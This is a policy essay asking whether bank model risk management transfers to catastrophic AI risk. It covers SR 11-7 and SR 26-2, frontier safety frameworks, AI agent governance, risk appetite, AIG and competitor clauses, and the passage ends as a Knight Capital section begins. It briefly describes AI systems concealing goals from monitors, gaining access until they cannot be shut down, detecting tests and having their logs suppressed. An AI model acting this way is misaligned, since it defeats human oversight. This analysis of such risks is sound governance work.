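# Does bank-style model risk management work for catastrophic AI risks?

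## Bank model risk management and catastrophic AI risk

Model risk management is how a bank limits the harm its quantitative models could cause it. Staff keep a list of the models and rank them by importance. People who did not build a model check it before the bank relies on it, and they keep checking for as long as it is in use. American bank supervisors have published guidance on parts of this since the 1990s, and some writers on AI policy now propose that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, copy the practice. It is not obvious that this would help much against the worst outcomes, such as an epidemic that someone started with an AI model's help, which would have little in common with a bank's losses on bad loans.

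### What a bank model is, and how it does harm

A credit score is the easiest bank model to picture. The bank enters a loan applicant's income, debts and repayment record into a formula that statisticians have fitted to thousands of earlier borrowers. The formula estimates the applicant's chance of default, for example 4% within two years. A loan officer or software compares that estimate with a cut-off to decide whether to lend.

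The official definition is only a little more general. It comes from the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to data to produce quantitative estimates. The inputs can be pure expert judgment, as long as the output is a number.

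The two agencies traced the harm to two causes. The first is that the model is wrong. The statisticians may have fitted the credit score to years in which hardly anyone lost a job, or a programmer may have swapped two columns of data, so the model gives 4% when it should give 9%.

The other is misuse of a model that works. Credit scores show how a bank can drift towards it. Banks had long used them to decide on individual applicants, and the OCC (2006) observed that they were now using such models to measure the risk of whole loan portfolios and to calculate regulatory capital, which raised model risk. The risk rises because a bank choosing between two applicants only needs the model to rank the safer one higher, while a bank deciding how much capital to hold needs a predicted default rate of 4% to be close to the actual rate.

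### The life of a bank model

Development begins with a written statement of the model's purpose. Misuse means departing from that purpose, so nobody can spot it unless the purpose is written down. The developers then choose data, record their assumptions and test the model on both ordinary and extreme inputs to find where it stops working. If the data do not resemble the bank's own customers, they have to record that too.

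The next step is validation, done mostly by people who had no part in building the model and have no stake in the result. They check whether the theory and data make sense for this use, and once the model has a track record, they compare its forecasts with outcomes. For a credit score, this largely means counting defaults to see, for example, whether about 4% of the applicants given a 4% chance of default did default.

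In *Model Validation* (2000), a bulletin that predates SR 11-7, the OCC wanted validators to document why they thought a model was valid, and internal auditors to verify that no model went into use without the validators' formal approval. Under SR 11-7, a bank that found serious defects in a model was to reject it or tightly restrict its use until the defects were fixed. The Federal Reserve and OCC also let banks use a model that they could not yet validate for lack of data, provided they told users and senior management about the gap and put other controls around the model. The agencies intended this exception for new models and new applications. For catastrophic AI risk, outcome data would normally be missing, so approval would mostly have to rely on the exception.

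People who use a model learn things about it that testing did not reveal. The agencies valued that feedback but did not rely on it, because a lending team will complain about a score that causes it to reject good customers but not about one that makes its results look better than they are.

Staff monitor the model while it is in use. They check that the inputs are still sound and that today's applicants still resemble the borrowers in the original data. They also count how often loan officers overrule the score, since frequent overrides that turn out well suggest that the model needs rebuilding. SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year.

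SR 11-7 contains little about retiring models. If outcomes keep falling outside the range the bank set in advance, the bank rebuilds the model and tests the old and new versions against the same outcomes before switching. Recently retired models stay on the bank's list of models.

Four arrangements support this. The inventory, a firm-wide list of models with their purposes, inputs, limits and responsible staff, lets a bank see when many decisions depend on the same data or assumption. Validation catches errors that the developers missed and establishes where the model is safe to use. Effective challenge means criticism from reviewers who know enough to spot a model's faults, gain nothing by overlooking them, and have enough standing to make the bank act. Under the three lines of defence, business units own the risk, a risk function challenges them, and internal audit checks both. In SR 11-7,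 the Federal Reserve and OCC describe nearly the same division, with roles for ownership, controls and compliance and a separate one for internal audit, but they do not use the phrase "three lines of defence".

### From credit-scoring rules to SR 26-2

The OCC's bulletin of May 2000 appears to be the first US guidance devoted to validating bank models of every kind. Earlier advice was in handbook booklets on particular subjects and in a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, which the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as withdrawn. By 2000 the OCC had seen several banks suffer serious consequences after relying on wrong estimates or reading too much into a model's results, and many more avoid large losses only by luck. It also complained that decision makers often mistook a model's estimate of risk for the worst case.

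Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks, investors and rating agencies valued mortgage securities with models based on decades in which house prices had not fallen nationwide. The models put the chance of mass default far too low. The Federal Reserve and OCC issued SR 11-7 in April 2011. It does not name the crisis, but its warning that loss estimates can grow too optimistic in calm times seems to reflect it. The new guidance replaced the 2000 bulletin (OCC, 2011) and extended well beyond validation to development, use, board oversight and audit. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank supervisor, adopted the guidance in 2017.

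SR 11-7 lasted fifteen years. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, which runs to 12 pages where the old text ran to 21. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with many or complicated models may still find that it applies. The definition of a model is narrower. A method now has to be "complex" to count, and simple spreadsheet arithmetic drops out, along with rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. (In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC had singled out spreadsheets as particularly prone to model risk.)

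The agencies also removed much of the detail. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's point-by-point comparison of the two texts, *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), they dropped the annual review of each model and the board's yearly approval of policy. They also no longer ask explicitly for a contingency plan in case a vendor's model becomes unavailable. They added a way to judge a model's materiality, or how much it matters. A bank considers how much business depends on the model's output and what the model is for, and it may do little more than monitor models that score low on both.

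The agencies also wrote that supervisors will not criticize a bank for failing to comply with the guidance. Under a footnote, supervisors may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. It is hard to judge how much this changes in practice, because SR 11-7 was also formally nonbinding, yet banks treated it as binding. American Banker's commentary on the change, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule despite its label. It also predicts that examiners will keep asking banks how they test and challenge their AI.

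They will have to ask with little written help from SR 26-2, which excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Generative AI produces text, images or code, and agentic AI takes actions through software tools. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, such as machine-learning credit scores. It does not cover an AI agent that issues refunds to customers, although the bank must still govern that agent under its general risk management. The exclusion is weak evidence on whether bank methods suit such systems, because the agencies based it on novelty and speed of change, not on a finding that the principles fail.

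In the April bulletin, the OCC said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In May, Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve (2026) was still publicly asking which aspects of model risk management should apply to AI. The request for information does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026, though in November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for generative and agentic systems in banks.

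### Catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an AI system causes or enables mass casualties, economic damage on a comparable scale, or a lasting loss of human control. People who study it worry about several pathways. In weapons misuse, an AI model helps someone with a little laboratory training and no expertise in pathogens through each step where attempts to make a biological weapon usually fail. In a large cyberattack, AI agents find flaws in software that hospitals, power grids and payment systems all run, and an attacker exploits the flaws everywhere within days. Loss of control can happen without a malicious person, when an AI system working with little supervision pursues something its developers did not intend, conceals this from the people monitoring it, and gains enough access to computers and money that they can no longer shut it down.

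These events differ from loan defaults most plainly in their low probability. A lender with 100,000 loans and a predicted annual default rate of 2% expects 2,000 defaults a year and will soon notice if it gets 3,000. A frontier developer has no such stream of outcomes, and ten years without a catastrophe would barely help anyone tell whether the yearly probability was one in a hundred or one in a thousand.

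These events can also cause many parties to fail together. When one bank's credit-scoring model fails, that bank loses money on its own loans and its competitors are mostly unaffected. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) describes how this changes when many firms run AI agents on the same underlying AI model. A fault in that model reaches all of them at once, and adding more agents doesn't lessen its effect. SR 11-7 called for banks to examine their models in aggregate and watch for shared data and assumptions, but this covered only each bank's own models.

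Most of the harm also falls outside the firm. The Federal Reserve and OCC said a bank should want its models checked because model risk is "ultimately borne by the bank as a whole". In SR 26-2 the agencies went further and defined model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. The victims of an engineered epidemic would mostly have no connection to the company whose AI model had helped cause it, and the company would bear the financial costs of their deaths only to the extent that courts or governments imposed them.

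Banking shares these features to some degree. The 2008 crisis was rare and systemic, and millions of people who had never worked in a bank lost their jobs or homes because of it. But banking also has capital rules, deposit insurance and outside supervisors to back up model risk management in such a crisis, and frontier developers have little that is equivalent.

Frontier developers do have frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on which AI capabilities require which safeguards before training or release continues. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. The details differ and change often, but the mechanism is much the same. The developer describes a capability threshold, such as an AI model being able to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. It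 then runs evaluations, which are tests of how close a new model comes to the threshold. If the model is close to the threshold or past it, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security around the model's weights, the learned numbers someone would need to copy it. Finally, it publishes a report on the tests and safeguards. To a banker, this would look like validation and approval for a single enormous model. The obvious difference is that the developer writes the thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed them, and can rewrite the policy.

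### Who thinks the practice carries over

Some of the confidence in bank methods comes from bankers and their former supervisors. Patrick Harker, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely, even though federal guidance stopped short of rules on AI. *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*, by the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, similarly argues that model risk management still covers the right basic questions, such as how a model works, how the bank tests it and who answers for it.

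Both positions concern banks that use AI. A bank can decline to buy an AI model or keep it away from customers' money, and it usually bears some of the loss if things go wrong. Both points are less true of the company that trained the model, so one can agree entirely with Harker and still doubt that the template would work at a frontier developer.

Some doubt that model risk management suits AI agents even at banks. GARP (2026), the professional association for risk managers, points out that SR 11-7 assumed that a model has a bounded scope, that its parameters stay fixed, and that someone can reconstruct afterwards how it reached a decision. AI agents strain all three assumptions.

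In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett suggests how an AI company could divide its risk work among the three lines. Schuett argues that this could expose risks that no team currently covers and help the board oversee management. The advice is about how to organise risk work, so a company could follow it in full without knowing how likely a catastrophe is.

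Sriram Nagaraj of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve Board, writing in a personal capacity, have made the most detailed attempt to identify which parts of bank risk management transfer to AI agents. They ask what each component would become for an AI agent. Their main verdicts follow.

| In a bank | For an AI agent | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Three lines of defence | Separate teams to build, control and audit agents | Yes |
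| Model inventory | A register of agents, ranked by autonomy, reversibility and reach | Yes |
| Review of a model's conceptual soundness | Review of the agent's design and of the limits around it | Yes |
| Effective challenge | Independent red-teaming, in which testers attack the system | Partly: real attackers adapt |
| Ongoing monitoring | Logs of behaviour, and a watch for changes in the underlying AI model | Partly: conditions shift, and the system may detect tests |
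| Expected-loss formula | Expected-harm formula | In structure only: the factors rise together |
| Reverse stress testing, which starts from failure and works back to its causes | The same, starting from a catastrophe | Yes, and it matters more |
| Diversification | Spreading work over many agents | No, if they share one AI model |
| Capital | Containment, such as permission limits and human review | No |

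The governance rows mostly carry over to AI, and the risk arithmetic partly does. For a loan, expected loss is the probability of default, times the share of the money the bank fails to recover, times the amount outstanding. A $200,000 loan with a 2% chance of default and a 40% loss if it defaults has an expected loss of $1,600. Nagaraj and Lee similarly calculate expected harm as the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times its "blast radius", meaning how many records, accounts or systems the action can reach. Severity is lower when someone is more likely to notice in time and be able to undo the damage.

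Nagaraj and Lee build the probability up from single steps. If each step carries a small chance *h* of a harmful action, and the agent takes *T* steps before anyone reviews its work, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. If *h* is one in a thousand, this chance is 4.9% over 50 steps and 9.5% over 100. Doubling the steps therefore slightly less than doubles the risk, although Nagaraj and Lee write that it raises the risk more than proportionally. An agent that runs longer without review is still riskier, and a company can choose how long it runs.

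Multiplying separate averages of the three factors underestimates expected harm. An attacker who takes over an agent worsens all three at once by making harmful actions more likely, suppressing the logs that would reveal them and widening the agent's access. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the true expected harm was 2.1 times the estimate from separate averages. Attacks caused 3% of all episodes but 98% of the worst 1%. Nagaraj and Lee chose the inputs for illustration, so the simulation shows how the error arises but not how large it would be in a real company.

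Nagaraj and Lee have different reasons for two of their outright rejections of bank practice. A credit score is an estimate, and someone usually has time to step in before a bad estimate causes a loss. An AI agent acts directly, so they would have a firm measure consequences rather than error. Their scheme has no counterpart to bank capital, mainly because no reserve can undo an irreversible harm.

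They study firms that deploy agents, though, which is a narrower subject than catastrophic risk from frontier AI. Their running example is an agent that handles customer sessions, where the harms are lost money, exposed data and compliance breaches. They maintain that the mathematics works for any kind of harm, and it may. The verdicts on governance are harder to apply to frontier AI, because they depend on the firm knowing what its agent can access and being able to revoke that access. A payments company, for example, can revoke an agent's permission to send money. But a developer often learns what an AI model can do only by testing it after training, and the developer's permissions don't apply to a stolen copy of the weights.

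## Deciding whose losses count

Before a bank ranks or validates its models, its directors have to decide which losses to prevent and how big a chance of those losses they will accept. A firm's risk appetite is the amount of risk its board says it will take. For example, a board might accept loan losses of up to 1% of lending in a bad year, and managers would then divide that figure into limits for each part of the business. Shareholders bear those losses first, so the board is mostly deciding for the people who elected it. The OCC has said that banks need no separate risk appetite for AI, which may be right for a bank that only uses AI. The directors of a frontier developer also have to decide how much weight to give losses to people who never bought its product.

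### How the standards define risk

In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and OCC defined model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences" from decisions based on wrong or misused model output. That phrase could cover harm to anyone, but the consequences they listed are financial loss, poor business and strategic decisions, and damage to the bank's reputation. They also wanted the most rigorous controls where a model's failure would particularly harm the bank's own financial condition. In the covering letter sent to banks in its district, *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2011) asked board members to keep model risk "within their tolerance" and did not mention the tolerance of anyone else.

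In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies count only "adverse financial consequences", such as financial loss, errors in financial statements, and flawed financial and risk management decisions. The list is open-ended, but it no longer includes damage to reputation, which was one way that harm to outsiders could also hurt a bank.

Companies outside banking more often start from two general standards for enterprise risk management, the practice of managing all of a firm's risks together and measuring them against the firm's own objectives. *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017), from COSO, a committee of American accounting and finance associations, defines risk as the possibility that events will affect whether a firm achieves its strategy and business objectives. *ISO 31000* (2018), from the International Organization for Standardization, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty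 on objectives".

Under either definition, how much harm to outsiders counts depends on the company's objectives. A chemical company that wants only profit would count a spill that poisoned a river as a risk only to the extent that it expected fines, lawsuits or lost customers. If its directors had also made it an objective not to poison anybody, the spill would count in full, even if nobody could trace it to the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a public purpose alongside profit, and its stated mission is to develop AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. An engineered epidemic would clearly affect that objective. A developer can therefore include catastrophe in an ordinary risk programme without changing the definitions, but someone has to choose to do so and can later reverse that choice.

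### When the harm is larger than the firm

The choice of whose losses to count matters most when the harm exceeds anything the firm could pay for. Suppose a firm worth $500 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm, leaving aside how anyone could estimate that chance. The expected harm to society is 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion a year. The firm cannot lose more than its own value, so its expected loss is 0.001 × $500 billion, or $0.5 billion a year.

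Suppose a safeguard costing the firm $2 billion a year would remove the danger entirely. Society would avoid $10 billion of expected harm, but the firm would save only $0.5 billion.

If *p* is the yearly probability, *H* the harm and *V* the value of the firm, society's expected loss is *p* × *H* and the firm's is *p* times the smaller of *H* and *V*. The safeguard would be worth buying for the firm only if *p* were above 1 in 250, but for society it would be worth buying if *p* were above 1 in 5,000. If *p* is between those two probabilities, managers can decide not to buy the safeguard even though they have calculated correctly and stayed within the risk appetite their board approved.

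The cap also takes away the firm's reason to make a catastrophe smaller. A measure that cut the harm from $10 trillion to $5 trillion would be worth $5 billion a year to society and nothing to the firm, which loses everything either way.

Real firms have somewhat more reason to prevent a catastrophe than this example implies, because executives and their families would have to live through it too, and investors who own shares in many companies would lose money on all of them. But the $0.5 billion is right only if the firm loses everything, and a court might never connect the disaster to the firm. The safeguard may also cost society more than $2 billion if it delays, say, a useful medicine, so the example doesn't show that every safeguard is worth having. Liability law and insurance can make the firm pay for some of the harm, but a company worth $500 billion can't pay $10 trillion.

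Most bank models can't cause losses large enough to reach the cap. A faulty credit-scoring model might cost a large bank a few hundred million dollars, which the bank can pay, so the bank's own loss is a fair guide to how much care to take with the model. This no longer holds when one firm's failure would bring down others.

### AIG in 2008

American International Group (AIG) was one of the world's largest insurers when it came close to doing that. *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), from the commission Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, describes what happened. A unit called AIG Financial Products sold credit default swaps, collecting regular fees in return for promising to cover the loss if a debt went unpaid. By 2007 the unit had sold this protection on $79 billion of securities built largely from mortgages, covering only the slices that would be last to lose money.

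The unit's model estimated credit losses, meaning money that borrowers would never repay. It gave 99.85% confidence that the owners of those slices would suffer no real economic loss, even in a recession as bad as the worst since the Second World War. But the contracts also required AIG to post cash collateral if the market value of the securities fell or if a rating agency downgraded AIG. Market values can fall long before anybody defaults, and the unit had no model of them. AIG's chief executive and its chief risk officer told the Commission that they had not known about the collateral terms until the demands began in July 2007, with a request from Goldman Sachs for $1.8 billion.

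By September 2008 AIG could not find the cash. The Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion, and the government's total commitment eventually passed $180 billion, because officials feared that AIG's collapse would cause losses throughout the financial system. The banks that had bought the swaps got full value for them. Shareholders gave up almost 80% of the company, and taxpayers took on a risk that no one had asked them about. The Treasury later reported that the government had recovered its money with a gain of $22.7 billion, but nobody could have guaranteed in 2008 that taxpayers would be repaid.

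The Commission's account only partly supports the view that AIG gambled with other people's money because its own losses were capped. AIG's executives had every reason to want the company to survive, and they missed a danger to AIG itself. A good validator who read the contracts could have caught that danger without considering the losses to society. But no validator at AIG had the job of estimating the damage that AIG's failure would do to everyone else, so the government ended up estimating it over a weekend.

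A frontier developer could make both mistakes. It might test carefully whether members of the public can get help with a weapon through its chat product but never examine what a thief could do with a copy of the weights, much as a bank might model defaults and forget collateral. Or it might study both routes but weigh the results only by the damage a scandal would do to the company.

### Critiques of enterprise risk management

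The crisis prompted broader criticism of how firms set their risk appetites. *The risk management of nothing* (Power, 2009) argued that an "impoverished" idea of risk appetite was part of the intellectual failure behind the crisis. Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, wanted boards and regulators to treat risk appetite as the product of a continuing process inside an organisation, in which values matter as much as metrics.

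Power also criticized enterprise risk management for stopping at the boundary of the firm, when the trouble in 2008 came from the connections between firms. Another criticism was that it followed the "logic of the audit trail", in which managers concentrate on whatever leaves evidence that they followed the procedure. Power concluded that the security this gives is at best limited to certain states of the world and at worst an illusion.

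The complaint about boundaries applies to AI developers with little adjustment. If five developers each accept a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, and the chances are independent, the public faces a yearly chance of roughly 1 in 200, a level of risk that no board approved. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, accepts that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on several developers and that what matters to society is the risk from all of them together. Anthropic uses this as a reason to promise less on its own.

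The audit-trail complaint applies in part to Anthropic. About once a year, the company commissions an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a developer could pass one every year while its AI models became more dangerous. But Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. When outsiders review one of these reports, they are supposed to criticise the reasoning itself. This is closer to the argument about values that Power wanted, though Anthropic still makes the case and decides the outcome.

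The word "appetite" may mislead people. *A futility perversity and jeopardy critique of risk appetite* (Marshall et al., 2018) warns that once a metaphor dominates an organisation, people stop questioning the logic that comes with it. This metaphor implies that whoever wants to take a risk also bears the consequences. That is roughly true of a bank that lends its shareholders' money, but a person who catches an engineered virus did not choose the risk and got none of the revenue.

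In *Managing Risks* (2012), Robert Kaplan and Anette Mikes, both then at Harvard Business School, sort risks into three kinds. Preventable risks, such as an employee taking bribes, bring the firm no benefit, and rules can largely stop them. Strategy risks are ones the firm takes on purpose for a return, as a bank does when it lends. External risks, such as earthquakes and recessions, arise outside the firm and beyond its control, so managers can only try to foresee them and reduce the damage. Kaplan and Mikes argue that companies too often treat all three as a matter of compliance, which works only for preventable risks.

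That warning applies well to AI. An engineer who switches off a safety filter without permission has created a preventable risk. A company that releases an AI model knowing it may help someone make a weapon is taking a strategy risk, and could do so while following every rule. A rival's reckless release is an external risk, which a company's internal rules cannot prevent.

Kaplan and Mikes's remedy for external risks carries over less well, because they have in mind outside events that damage the firm, whereas catastrophic AI harm can start inside the firm and damage everyone else. A developer that followed their advice exactly might run scenarios, build up reserves and remain financially healthy through an AI-assisted epidemic, but that would do little for the people who caught the disease.

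### Writing society's losses into the appetite

A firm's directors can include harm to society in its risk appetite, not just the firm's own losses. Frontier developers have done this, at least in their written policies. Anthropic says its policy is meant to make the benefits of its models exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". The company uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems.

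OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, defines harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The damage counts no matter who suffers it, and whether or not OpenAI would have to pay for it. The bank guidance contains no comparable definition.

The risk appetite then takes effect through the frameworks' capability thresholds. The table paraphrases all four thresholds in Anthropic's current policy and the one that OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) applies to an AI model for the first time.

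| Developer | Threshold | What the AI model or system can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic | Novel chemical or biological weapons | Stand in for scarce experts, so that a well-funded team could develop a weapon with effects on the scale of COVID-19 or worse |
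| Anthropic | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much likelier, and irreversibly so, because people rely on the system and give it wide access |
| Anthropic | Automated research | Replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress |
| OpenAI | Critical cybersecurity capability | Find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step |

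These thresholds mark the point at which a capability calls for more protection, but unlike a bank's risk appetite, they don't set how much risk may remain afterwards. For known weapons, Anthropic thinks a developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. A bank's board would want to know how much counts as significant. Anthropic gives no figure, and it may not be possible to give an honest one because such probabilities are so hard to estimate.

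The firm can also change its risk appetite. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 and amended it four times by July, changing the threshold for automated research twice and the threshold for novel weapons once. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors. Some of the changes look like sensible corrections, and Anthropic publishes a log of them, but the people exposed to the risk have no say in them.

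Still, developers sometimes take safety measures that a capped-loss calculation would not obviously justify. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Self-interest could explain both decisions, because a serious incident could drive away customers and bring regulation. But a firm that counted only next year's profit would probably not hold back its best product.

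### If a competitor goes ahead without safeguards

A commitment to society is hardest to keep when a rival ignores the same danger, and OpenAI has reserved the right to relax its commitment in that case. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, then acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August, according to Constantin, it was rewriting the document, so these terms may not last.

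For some risks, even a developer that cared only about society would want the clause. Suppose two firms offer equally capable AI models, and expected harm from misuse is $10 billion a year if neither has the $2 billion safeguard from the earlier example. If only one firm buys it, most attackers switch to the other firm's model, and the harm falls to $9 billion. If both buy it, the harm falls to zero. The first firm to act spends $2 billion to prevent $1 billion of harm, and the second spends $2 billion to prevent $9 billion. Each should therefore buy the safeguard only if the other does, even though both buying it would be best for society.

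The argument assumes that attackers can switch to another company's AI model. It works for a novice seeking help with a known pathogen, who needs only one model that will provide it. It is much weaker for loss of control, because if one company's AI system might escape supervision, a second company that drops its own monitoring adds another system that might escape. A competitor clause would be easier to defend if it distinguished between these cases. The conditions OpenAI lists do so only to the extent that an honest estimate of the overall risk would reflect the difference.

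Anthropic's current policy, by contrast, has no general clause for lowering safeguards when a rival does. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It expects to meet its own recommendation for known chemical and biological weapons, but the gap between its plans and its recommendation is much wider for automated research. There, it recommends that even users backed by the most capable states should not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe, but says it cannot guarantee the safety of AI that advanced.

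An appendix then makes Anthropic's commitment to delay depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a model past the automated-research threshold, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon follow, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that all rivals at that level have good safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic promises no delay in the case that seems most likely, in which several developers are roughly level and at least one is careless, although it says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover.

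It also has a rule for arguments like the one in the two-firm example, a type of reasoning it calls marginal risk analysis. If Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high, and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it has to publish how its safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report. This resembles a bank's escalation rules, which require more senior approval for riskier exceptions.

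Anthropic describes the change as a departure from an earlier promise to keep its models' risk acceptable whatever other developers did, but the old promise was less firm than that suggests. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the October 2024 version, reproduces a footnote that already allowed for a rival passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside the company, points out that the policy always contained language about revising key commitments if others did not make similar ones. The main change in 2026 was that the company said so more openly. Its chief science officer told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

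In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not keep, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. Both reactions seem right. A bank is in a somewhat better position, since its supervisor can hold its competitors to the same rules. Anthropic thinks the best way to put its recommendations into practice would probably be for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and testing and would limit the pace of development at the frontier.

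### Weaknesses in deployed cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a danger to people who are mostly not their customers. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

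Someone who has never used a chatbot may still rely on the affected cryptography, perhaps through a hospital or an employer. A bank that found a fault in its credit-scoring model could stop most of the harm by withdrawing the model. Anthropic and OpenAI could not remove a mathematical weakness in the cryptography by withdrawing their AI models, and anyone else with a capable enough model might find it too.

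The companies acted largely as a firm would if outsiders' losses counted. They promptly told the US government about their findings and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They also restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods, and began strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help people attack widely used cryptography. They had their own reasons to be careful, since their systems also need secure cryptography. Still, their conduct is better evidence for the reply than any policy wording, because they were deciding what to do with something dangerous they already had.

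The policies offered less guidance. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's July policy concerns cyberattacks or codebreaking. OpenAI's critical cybersecurity threshold comes closer, but it describes an AI model that breaks into well-protected systems, which is not quite the same as a flaw in the mathematics those systems rely on. A list of thresholds covers only the catastrophes people thought of when writing it, while a general commitment to count harm to outsiders would also cover this one.

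Both companies are moving their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. After that, a risk programme that measured only losses to the firm could mark much of the problem as solved, even though a clinic still running the old cryptography would be as exposed as before.

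## Listing and ranking the models

Once a board has decided whose losses count, someone has to find out which models could cause them. A large bank may run more than a thousand models, and some of the people who built them will have left, so the bank keeps a model inventory. It then examines each model on the list as closely as its importance warrants.

### What a bank records about each model

Under SR 11-7, as the FDIC (2024) posts it for its banks, each business line may keep its own list of models, but one party must maintain a list for the whole firm, including models still in development. Each entry records the model's purpose, inputs, limits and responsible staff, which other models feed into it, and how long the bank expects it to remain valid.

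The table gives two invented entries, one for a credit score and one for an AI agent that a frontier developer might use on its own software.

| Field | Credit score | AI coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate a card applicant's chance of default within two years | Repair faults in the company's internal software |
| Owner | Head of card lending | Head of engineering tools |
| Inputs | Application form, credit-bureau record | Source code, error logs, web pages it reads |
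| Limits on use | Not for mortgages or for setting capital | No access to model weights or customer data |
| Validation status | Passed in March 2026, next due in March 2027 | Passed before launch, due again after any change of AI model, prompt or tool |
| Dependencies | The bureau's data feed, a model that estimates income | The underlying AI model, its tools, a second agent that reviews its code |

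OSFI's *Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's bank supervisor, takes effect in May 2027 and calls for much the same fields. It also calls for institutions to check periodically for unlisted models. This check is probably the most useful part, because a wrong entry is far easier to spot than a missing one. Under SR 11-7, internal auditors had a similar job. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other US agencies dropped the detailed fields and now describe an inventory as "common industry practice", with enough information to understand the risks.

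### Knight Capital in August 2012

Forgotten software nearly destroyed Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets, described the failure in its 2013 order against the firm.

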